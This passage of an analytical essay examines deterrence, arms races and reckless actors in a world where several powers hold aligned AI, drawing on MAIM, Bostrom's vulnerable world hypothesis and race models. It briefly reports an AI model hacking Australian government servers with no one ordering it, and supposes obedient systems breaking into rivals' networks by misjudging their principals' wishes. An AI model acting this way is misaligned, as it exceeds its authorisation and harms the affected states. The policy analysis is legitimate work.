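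The same fear underlies the case for sabotage in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That case rests partly on the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. This could mean the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. China would have much less to fear if it had a comparable system.

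Small leads may not stay small, however. A power four months ahead of its rival has AI that is about 26 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. A sudden acceleration could therefore revive the reasons for sabotage even among rivals that had long been nearly equal.

Alignment would remove one reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to worry if it runs a reckless AI project, because nobody might be able to control the result. If everyone knows how to make AI obedient, allies lose that worry and the remaining dispute is over who gets the power, so a state planning sabotage would find it harder to gather support.

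The damage would also be harder to limit. A project to train a new model may occupy one enormous site, but a working system can have copies in thousands of places, on computers that also serve hospitals, factories and the army. An attack thorough enough to disable it would be an attack on the whole country. The system would also help its principal repair the damage and hide new projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM becomes unstable if AI projects can resist sabotage, because only the threat of missiles is left. Among equals, MAIM might therefore slow a large, visible attempt to leap ahead, but it would do little about a hidden one and nothing about weapons a rival had already built. The powers would still need the threat of retaliation to deter the use of those weapons.

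### Two powers or several

MAIM and most other theories of deterrence describe two rivals. In 1964 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers are safer than several. He reasoned that two powers form only one pair that can go to war, compared with six pairs among four powers. With only two powers, each government also knows whom to watch, so it is less likely to misjudge the danger. Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite that same year. They thought arms races were less likely to end in war when there were more powers, because no government could give its full attention to any one rival. With four powers, a government can give each rival an average of a third of its attention.

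Advanced AI would weaken both arguments. A government with enough AI systems could watch three rivals as closely as one, and respond to every new weapon they built. Divided attention would then do little to slow an arms race. Better observation would also reduce the misjudgements that worried Waltz, except where rivals used their own AI to deceive.

History doesn't settle whether having more major powers makes war between them more likely. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reviews the research and finds that wars are more common in multipolar periods, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. The evidence is thin because most of history has been multipolar. The main example of a two-power world is the Cold War, when nuclear weapons may have kept the peace regardless of the number of powers.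 Scholars also disagree on how to classify particular years. Three analyses described 1919 in three different ways, one of them as a world with a single dominant power.

By 1993 Waltz thought that nuclear weapons would give a world with several major powers much of the simplicity of a two-power world. In older balances of power, a state's safety depended on who was allied with whom, and one defection could leave it defenceless. A state that can destroy any attacker has less need to keep track of alliances.

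Each major power has to consider an attack by two rivals together. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, China's build-up of its nuclear forces has turned a contest once dominated by Washington and Moscow into a less stable one among three powers. If each of the three wants as many weapons as the other two combined, they can't all succeed. When all have 1,000, each needs 2,000, and when all have 2,000, each needs 4,000. They can avoid this if each wants only enough weapons to retaliate, though each still needs a larger margin than it would against one rival. If one attacker destroyed half of a force of 400 missiles, 200 would survive, and if a second attacker then destroyed half of those, 100 would survive.

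With three or more powers, the victim of a secret attack also has more than one suspect. A third power might gain from a war between the other two and try to start one by attacking one of them while posing as the other. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. Such deception matters less for nuclear missiles, which have visible launch sites, than for the smaller, more deniable attacks that threats already deter poorly.

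### Attacks that nobody ordered

An attack may also happen without any government choosing it. In September 2026, on the second day of Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Australia's prime minister said the breach had happened in June. In a commentary in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert took the breach as the first sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect Washington, but China might have suspected it if the servers had belonged to the Chinese defence ministry.

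Reliable alignment would prevent some of these incidents but not all. An obedient system told to find out what a rival was planning might misjudge what its principal would allow and break into the rival's missile-warning network. A company's system could also carry out the company's wishes without the government knowing. The victim would see an attack from American territory and have to guess who was responsible.

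An intrusion becomes a war only if someone decides to respond with force. Mueller considers there to be strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. This is reassuring if leaders have time to investigate, but less so if they have handed the decision to retaliate to a machine or fear that the intrusion is the start of a disarming strike.

A victim can look at what the intruder did to judge whether an intrusion was deliberate. An attacker preparing for war would be more likely to target military communications than a public website, to strike while its troops were moving, and to continue after a complaint. The other government's response is also evidence if an innocent government would find it easier to give than a guilty one would. Suppose the victim initially puts the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at 20 per cent. Suppose also that an innocent government would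 apologise nine times out of ten, and a guilty one, hoping to escape blame, six times out of ten. An apology would then lower the chance only to about 14 per cent.

Now suppose the other government can open the AI system's records to inspectors. An innocent government might open them only half the time, because they contain secrets, but a guilty one would do so perhaps 2 per cent of the time. If the government opens them, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 1 per cent. If it refuses, the chance rises to about 33 per cent.

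Records are convincing only if nobody can forge them, and advanced AI would be good at forgery. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage suggests that special hardware could certify certain facts about an AI system without revealing everything else. The powers would have to install this hardware before an incident, when neither had anything to hide about it. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them.

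If victims forgive accidents, attackers can disguise deliberate attacks as accidents. In the first example, a 0.2 chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. If half of all deliberate attacks could pass as accidents and be forgiven, that chance would fall to 0.1, too low to deter the attack. Retaliating against every intrusion would make this disguise useless, but could start a war over a mistake. A victim might instead demand compensation for every intrusion, whoever ordered it, and reserve military retaliation for those that caused grave harm or continued after a warning. An attacker would then gain less by disguising an attack as an accident, and governments would have a reason to control what their companies' systems do abroad.

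## Whether one reckless actor can be stopped

Retaliation deters only those who have something to lose and expect the victim to find them. A *reckless actor*, a holder of advanced AI who is willing to risk or cause catastrophe and is little moved by threats, may meet neither condition. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what such an actor can look like. It had money, trained scientists and a belief that the end of the world was near. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody fell ill because they had used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a capable and obedient AI system would have told them about. In 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people.

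A group like Aum may have little that anyone could threaten, whereas a rival state has a capital, an army and a population that its leaders want to keep. The group can also work in a rented building that looks like any other. A group that wants to release a disease needs to succeed only once, while a state that wants to conquer its neighbour has to keep winning for months or years.

Some reckless actors want destruction, but *AI Safety in a Vulnerable World* points out that catastrophe may only require actors who will risk destroying each other to defend themselves or pursue their own interests. Strong defences may discourage a ruler from gambling on world conquest, because the ruler wants to win. Someone who wants the catastrophe itself may try however poor the odds are, so defences have to actually stop the attempt.

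### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged other physicists to stop publishing, but persuading them would have meant explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs.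 Among billions of people, hundreds would probably have destroyed a city each, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems that involve vital security interests, and people's motives vary widely, with some people (the "apocalyptic residual") willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the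 hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
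| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A lone reckless actor is a Type 1 problem in Bostrom's classification, while the first-strike game between major powers is Type 2a and Critch's production web resembles Type 2b. A weapon can create a Type 1 problem without being very easy to make if it is destructive enough. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably not if they could make a disease that kills billions.

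Barak rejects the hypothesis because damage depends on relative power and because well-resourced aligned systems would find each dangerous technology first. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives the example of laser enrichment, which could make nuclear weapons cheaper. Barak also expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as an attacker's effort increases. AI may change how much effort each level of damage takes, but wiping out humanity would still be extremely hard.

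Bostrom's and Barak's positions conflict less than they appear to. An attack that killed a fifth of humanity would count as devastation under Bostrom's definition without contradicting Barak's claim about extinction. If defenders controlled most of the computing power and constantly watched for misuse, the world would already have partly left the semi-anarchic condition.

They differ more over how much warning there will be. The pandemic restrictions that Barak cites came only after the virus had begun to spread. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. That might leave hours or days to respond. Defenders who discovered the danger first would have longer if they could keep it secret while they prepared.

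### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that each holder of advanced AI has an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of attempting a catastrophe. The table compares 9 holders, the present number of nuclear states, with 100:

| Holders | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance of an attempt in 20 years | Yearly chance of catastrophe if defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.4% | 59% | 0.05% |
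| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

When the yearly risk is small, it roughly equals the number of holders, times the chance that each makes an attempt that year, times the share of attempts that succeed. Defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts reduce the risk a hundredfold, but a hundredfold increase in holders would cancel that reduction. Even a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, as in the last row, adds up to about 10 per cent over 20 years.

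Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same model for engineered diseases. If *E* actors can each end civilisation and each has a chance *P* per year of doing so, the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. To estimate how many people might one day have the skill, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years, compared with 251 years if only 2,755 actors had the means. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and nobody knows whether such a plague is possible, so these calculations show only how strongly survival time depends on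 the number of people able to release one.

The assumption that all the holders are alike and act independently leaves out how much they may differ. An average of 0.5 per cent could mean that 99 holders would never attempt a catastrophe and the last has a 50 per cent chance of doing so each year. Removing that one holder would then end the danger, while removing half the holders at random would only halve it on average. Sotos mentions the extreme case of someone who acquires the technology in order to use it, whose chance of attempting a catastrophe is 100 per cent. Later holders may be more likely than the first to have such motives, so the average could rise as AI spreads.

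Attempts may also cluster, because one war or one much-publicised attack could set off many. If all 100 holders made their attempts in the same year, the chance of any attempt in a given year would fall from 39 to 0.5 per cent. But the defenders would then face 100 attacks at once, and even if they had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

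The figure of 0.5 per cent may be too high. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, though Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. At exactly one in a million, 100 holders chosen at random would have only about a 1-in-10,000 chance of including such a person, but 100 million holders would include about a hundred. So when there are few holders, most of the danger probably comes from gambles, panic and misjudgement. Good intentions don't remove this danger, because if many holders each decide separately whether some drastic act is wise, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to act. Bostrom calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

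### Making attacks fail

Strong defences work even against people who aren't deterred by threats. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". In a passage that Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that universal surveillance by a single dominant power is unworkable in a world that has no such power. A powerful AI could also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Protective masks and secure software don't require anyone to identify the attacker in advance, and they usually alarm neighbours less than a fleet of systems that hunts for enemies.

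Many holders of aligned AI could strengthen these defences considerably. Each can search its own software for flaws and design its own vaccines, and if it shares what it finds, the others benefit. The evidence so far suggests this will probably help more against hackers than against diseases.

Several imperfect defences can be strong together. If an attack has to get past three independent layers that each stop 80 per cent of attempts, less than 1 per cent will get through. But a clever attacker will look for a route that avoids two of the layers, and 20 per cent of attempts by that route will succeed. The defences also have to keep improving as AI spreads. If the number of holders doubled every year, then in less than seven years the growth would cancel the benefit of stopping 99 per cent of attempts.

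Governments may also fail to build defences they know how to build. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay observes that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defences. An aligned AI can make protection cheaper and warn its principal about the danger, but it can't make the principal pay for it. Powers may also protect their own people and leave everyone else exposed.

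### Finding the attacker in time

Barak considers detection more important than prevention, and cites his former colleague Butler Lampson's saying that alarms do more than locks to prevent burglary. If an AI model refuses to help with a biological weapon, the person asking may look for help elsewhere. Refusal also turns away people with good reasons for asking, who may be, say, 90 per cent of those who ask a certain question. Barak suggests that AI companies verify who their customers are and investigate suspicious patterns of use. Companies can flag many more cases than they refuse, because a flag does not stop an honest customer from getting an answer.

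Plotters are so rare that even an accurate monitor would flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose one in a million of a billion users is planning mass murder, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of plotters but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people. No police force could investigate them all, but aligned AI systems might. If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first, about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people would remain. That number is manageable, but the AI systems would have looked closely into the lives of about a million people to reach it.

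This kind of monitoring covers only people who use somebody else's system. The hidden factories in Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* could be underground, or as far from Earth as necessary. Rivals would have to detect them from their purchases, electricity use or waste heat. An automated project would also employ few people who might talk, whereas the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands, and defectors revealed its true size.

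Having many holders could help with detection. Suppose each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing any other's plot in time to stop it. A plotter among 9 holders has 8 watchers and escapes them all 66 per cent of the time, while a plotter among 100 has 99 watchers and escapes them all less than 1 per cent of the time. If each holder still has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of making an attempt, the yearly chance of an unstopped attempt is about 3 per cent with 9 holders and 0.3 per cent with 100. The larger group is then safer, which reverses the earlier result.

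But watchers with similar AI systems and the same satellite images would tend to miss the same plots. If either all of them or none of them noticed each plot, 99 watchers would be no better than one, and the yearly chance with 100 holders would be about 38 per cent. Adding holders improves safety only if they look in different ways and share what they find.

Defenders also need time to act. A reader of Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* suggests that they might not have to strike before a hostile AI exists, because its hostility may become clear before it has the resources to do much harm. If that gives defenders months, they can investigate and make arrests, but if it gives them only days, they may have to act on a guess. Once the attacker has a weapon, it can also threaten anyone who tries to interfere. A reader of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes the fear that an AI could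 build "mirror bacteria", whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life, and use them to make humanity obey.

### Rules that bind only the defender

The law limits what defenders can do with a warning. A security company may protect its clients' computers but usually may not break into the attacker's. The police can act only within their own territory and generally need evidence of a crime. Armies and secret services can reach further, but an operation on another state's soil may count as an act of war. An AI system that works for any of them must follow the same rules, so if the police need a warrant, their system does too. An attacker who ignores the law can steal computing power, blackmail officials and move across borders without waiting for permission.

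Such delays matter more when events move fast. If a hostile program doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours, a two-day wait for a court order lets it grow 256-fold.

Legal authority also helps defenders, because they can hire openly, raise taxes, and ask banks and telephone companies for help. Legislatures and courts can authorise quick action. In 2021 an American court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers without first asking the owners. But the order covered only computers in the United States, and wider emergency powers would give officials more opportunity for abuse.

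Two kinds of reckless actor would be especially hard to stop lawfully. One stays within the law until the final step, for example by buying factories and laboratory equipment that have ordinary uses. The other is a government, which can make its own preparations legal. Other states would have to choose between respecting its sovereignty and attacking it based on a prediction.

### Keeping the number of holders small

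If every new holder adds to the risk, the obvious remedy is to have fewer. Bostrom suggests several partial measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Governments could vet the staff of certain laboratories while a dangerous technique still required rare skills. They could also slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, which he calls *differential technological development*. He regards such measures as limited because the ingredients will sometimes be widely available and other scientists can rediscover what a government censors.

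Advanced chips are a little like enriched uranium, since only a few factories can make them, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. The best downloadable models are already only months behind the leading ones. Better methods may also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. If that number fell tenfold each year, a project that requires 100,000 chips today would require only 100 in three years. A limit on large collections of chips would then have to become steadily stricter to keep working.

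Each holder of aligned AI can tell its system to guard its own files and to refuse customers who want weapons. But one leak is enough to spread a model to everyone. If each of 9 holders had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of losing or publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did would be 37 per cent per year. Having many holders makes secrets harder to keep, though it helps with detection if they watch independently.

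Another reason Tyre is pessimistic about bans is that governments would have to predict which weapons the next generation of AI might discover and ban them in advance. If humanity could do that, Tyre argues, it should ban artificial general intelligence itself, the "master adversarial technology". This shows that bans are hard, but they might be easier later. Powers that already had aligned AI would have better monitoring tools, and they would share an interest in keeping newcomers out, as the nuclear powers did when they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those left out would have reason to see the arrangement as a cartel.

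### Enforcement by many

The holders could police one another instead of relying on one enforcer. Tyre imagines a "lattice" of AI systems that all punish anyone who breaks a rule against mass destruction. Each member has a reason to support the lattice as long as that member could not overthrow it. For example, if a member values keeping the rules at 50, a successful revolt at 100 and a failed one at 0, it should stay loyal unless its chance of success is above one half.

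The lattice depends on the same conditions that Tyre thinks would let the world do without a pivotal act: no cheap or hard-to-detect weapon that favours attackers or the cleverer side, no large lead, and no collusion between the systems. Alignment makes the systems less likely to conspire against their principals, but the principals can still collude, for instance if two powers protect an ally that has broken the rules.

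Members of the lattice may also leave it to others to stop an attacker. Suppose this takes seven of ten powers, and each would rather not take part. If each joins with an independent probability of 70 per cent, at least seven will join only about 65 per cent of the time. If that probability is 90 per cent, at least seven will join almost 99 per cent of the time. The lattice therefore needs a further rule against standing aside, and members willing to enforce that rule too.

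Tyre's argument assumes that members respond to incentives, which a truly reckless actor may not. The lattice could still stop such an actor by force if it noticed in time. To make that possible, Herd suggests that a coalition of loosely cooperating AI systems and their principals could monitor the whole world. Strong encryption might let them do this without destroying everyone's privacy, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro has proposed, but Herd does not know whether that is possible. Herd admits that monitoring without this protection would not be pleasant, but thinks it may still be worth considering.

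*Multi-sovereign deterrence*, a scheme from 2026, would extend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by adding an international organisation that would gather most of the world's advanced chips into a few monitored sites and develop the most capable AI there. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the heavy industry of recent enemies under a common authority in the 1950s. The organisation could cut off a member's access to AI in stages. Separately, a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a site remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

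The scheme's great advantage against a reckless actor is that it reduces the number of independent AI holders and monitors how each uses its AI. But it requires an almost complete count of the world's chips, which raises the problem of verifying treaties, and it would do nothing about a disease that somebody had already designed. It would also be hard to introduce once several powers had advanced AI, because they would have to surrender chips that their own defence relied on. To bring in unwilling states, countries such as France and Britain would announce in advance a series of escalating responses that could end in missile strikes. The scheme's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm.

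### The danger from the enforcers

Adding enforcers raises the risk, just as adding holders does. If 20 states can each decide alone to bomb an AI site, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake, there is an 18 per cent chance each year of at least one mistaken attack. Requiring six of the 20 to agree reduces that chance to less than one in a million. But their mistakes would probably not be independent, since the six might all rely on the same false intelligence report.

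The number of votes required also determines how easily members can protect a dangerous project. If any six of 20 members can switch off a site, 15 must refuse to keep it running. If a majority of 11 is required, only ten must refuse. A low threshold makes it harder to shield a reckless member, but it also lets a small hostile bloc shut down a harmless rival. It might help to set a low threshold for short pauses and a high one for actions that cause lasting damage.

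Surveillance presents a similar choice. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers, who can talk to the wearer or send the police. It would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It might stop people like the members of Aum, and much ordinary crime. It could also help a dictator crush any opposition or a majority suppress unpopular beliefs. Bostrom mentions these dangers but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

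Such a system would take years to build, so waiting until the danger is obvious could be too late. Building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off is also risky, because a later government could switch it on. Bostrom suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before it operates, and so that officials see only the information they need. Aligned AI could make this more practical. An AI system could watch the recordings, report only evidence of a planned mass killing, and delete everything else before anyone saw it. But an intent-aligned system does this only as long as its principal wants it to. It would be safer if several rivals had to approve any change to its instructions.

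Domestic surveillance may also miss the people who run it, since they could exempt themselves. These officials often control the state's most powerful AI too, and while few people control such AI, they are among the most likely sources of a catastrophe. Bostrom warns that stronger control at home may even make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Only other powers are in a position to monitor the officials who run a state's surveillance, and such powers exist in a world with several powers but not under a singleton.

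## Arms racing between holders of aligned AI

Powers that watch one another closely also try to stay ahead of one another, and would do so even if every AI system obeyed its principal. They would want stronger models, which can find more flaws in a rival's software and design better weapons. They would also want the weapons themselves, and the mines, power stations and factories needed to make them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that drones need minerals, components, electricity and organised military units as well as software, and that one country might have the best model while another uses AI in more factories. The powers could therefore compete in several races at once, each with a different leader.

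Rival powers would also compete to make decisions faster. If one side's machines can strike within minutes, the other side loses time by asking a human for approval. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that shorter decision times make errors more likely and leave less time for hotline calls. Suppose one power's warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years on average, and human officers catch 19 out of 20. A mistaken counter-attack then happens about once in 200 years. If the power removes the officers to save time, it happens about once in ten years, and if four powers with similar systems do the same, about once in two and a half years. Each power might prefer that all of them keep their officers, but none wants to be the only one that does.

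### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how competition can make AI developers less cautious. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

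A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but cutting corners on safety matters more when µ is small.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 51 per cent, which adds about 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff. But it also adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. Lowering safety therefore raises a team's expected payoff as long as *s* is above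 0.5, so both teams come down to 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff falls to 0.25. For two teams in general, the equilibrium is *s* = µ/(2*e*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and the enmity, *e*, is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing anything below 0.2. The leader therefore has to choose 0.3, where the follower cannot get ahead even with no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader far enough ahead can choose complete safety.

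The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk of disaster. More teams and more information usually raise it. But if µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk with two teams falls from 56 per cent when each knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when they know each other's capabilities too. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

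Armstrong and colleagues were concerned with losing control of AI. If alignment is solved and requires no sacrifice, that danger disappears and the percentages in the table no longer apply. But rivals still face the same pressure to neglect safety wherever precautions slow them down and an accident would hurt everybody, as with an engineered disease that might escape or an automated warning system that nobody has tested properly. Enmity also remains, and the fear of losing may grow, because a rival that wins with an obedient system gets everything that system can deliver, whereas one that loses control of its AI gains nothing by winning.

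The model's assumption that the race ends when one team succeeds is harder to apply to a multipolar world. In that world, several powers already have aligned AI, and each new weapon starts another race with its own risk of disaster.

### Desperate laggards and the role of luck

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) defines disaster more broadly, to include accidental escalation of a crisis and weapons that fall into terrorists' hands, so its model applies more directly to aligned AI. In the model, two states learn about a technology over time, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is risky. Once it has reached the second level, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level can deploy without risk, so a state may benefit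 from waiting.

Waiting to make a system safer doesn't help a state that expects to lose before the system is ready. In a simplified model, a laggard that waits is certain to lose. If it deploys a crude version now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. If the harm from a disaster is 1 and the harm from losing is *e*, the gamble is worth taking when *e* is above about 0.27. If the laggard's chance of winning is only 5 per cent, *e* must be above 0.75. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that is desperate to avoid losing and has a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, and the danger falls. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that moderate rivals and weak laggards hold back from the risky technology until they draw level.

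Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one of the paper's calculations, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their riskiest version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle into deploying nothing while one is behind and only the safer version once they are level. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though further improvements eventually reduce the total risk. Solving alignment would be a very large safety improvement, but it might still lead states to deploy autonomous weapons they now distrust, and those weapons could cause accidents for reasons other than misalignment.

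In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. The chance that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives about a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 50. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states have little reason to cut corners if luck will settle the result.

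This changes the finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In other races openness helps, because a state that learns it is far behind stops gambling. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its true strength, the build-up might not have happened. By contrast, South Africa assembled six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking a race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. These cases illustrate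 the logic well but are weak tests of it, because they mostly show how hard states raced and show little about how many precautions they dropped.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears all of the lost speed from its own caution but receives only part of the benefit. In a multipolar world, the loser could normally still cause a disaster, because it would keep its laboratories and its AI.

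### When self-interest favours a halt

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. In their model, a state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe brings a loss of *C*. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's odds of winning but does not guarantee a win.

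For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following values of *C* above which a pause is the better choice:

| | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, little uncertainty** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7)** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Winner takes all, more uncertainty** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values they are in an assurance game, where each will pause if it trusts the other to. The result is less hopeful when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. For any *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the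 leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues say the perceived harm of losing control of AI has risen since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are modest evidence of what states will do, because the paper's latest example of government action dates from 2024.

Solving alignment would also remove much of the reason to pause. Suppose racing improved a state's odds as much as before but carried only a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, neither state would then join a pause unless *C* exceeded about 38, up from 1.6. Holders of aligned AI would have an equally strong reason to stop only if they faced some other shared danger, such as an uncontrollable disease.

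### Why the models disagree

Roussel and colleagues present their large penalty for catastrophe as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it has the same effect as lowering enmity in that model, which already made restraint easier. A player's choice depends on how much worse losing is than winning, relative to how much worse disaster is than winning. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −1.6, then losing is 1 worse than winning and disaster is 2.6 worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is an enmity of 1/2.6, or about 0.38.

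The bigger difference is in the players' choices. In the original model, teams can cut safety by tiny amounts. If two equally capable teams know everything, each can win outright by being slightly less careful than the other, so their safety level falls to zero at any enmity above 0. In the moratorium model, states can make only one large cut, and a state that takes that risk might still lose, so equal rivals can both hold back. Stafford and colleagues add the option of waiting to learn more, which explains why a desperate laggard can be more dangerous than a close rival.

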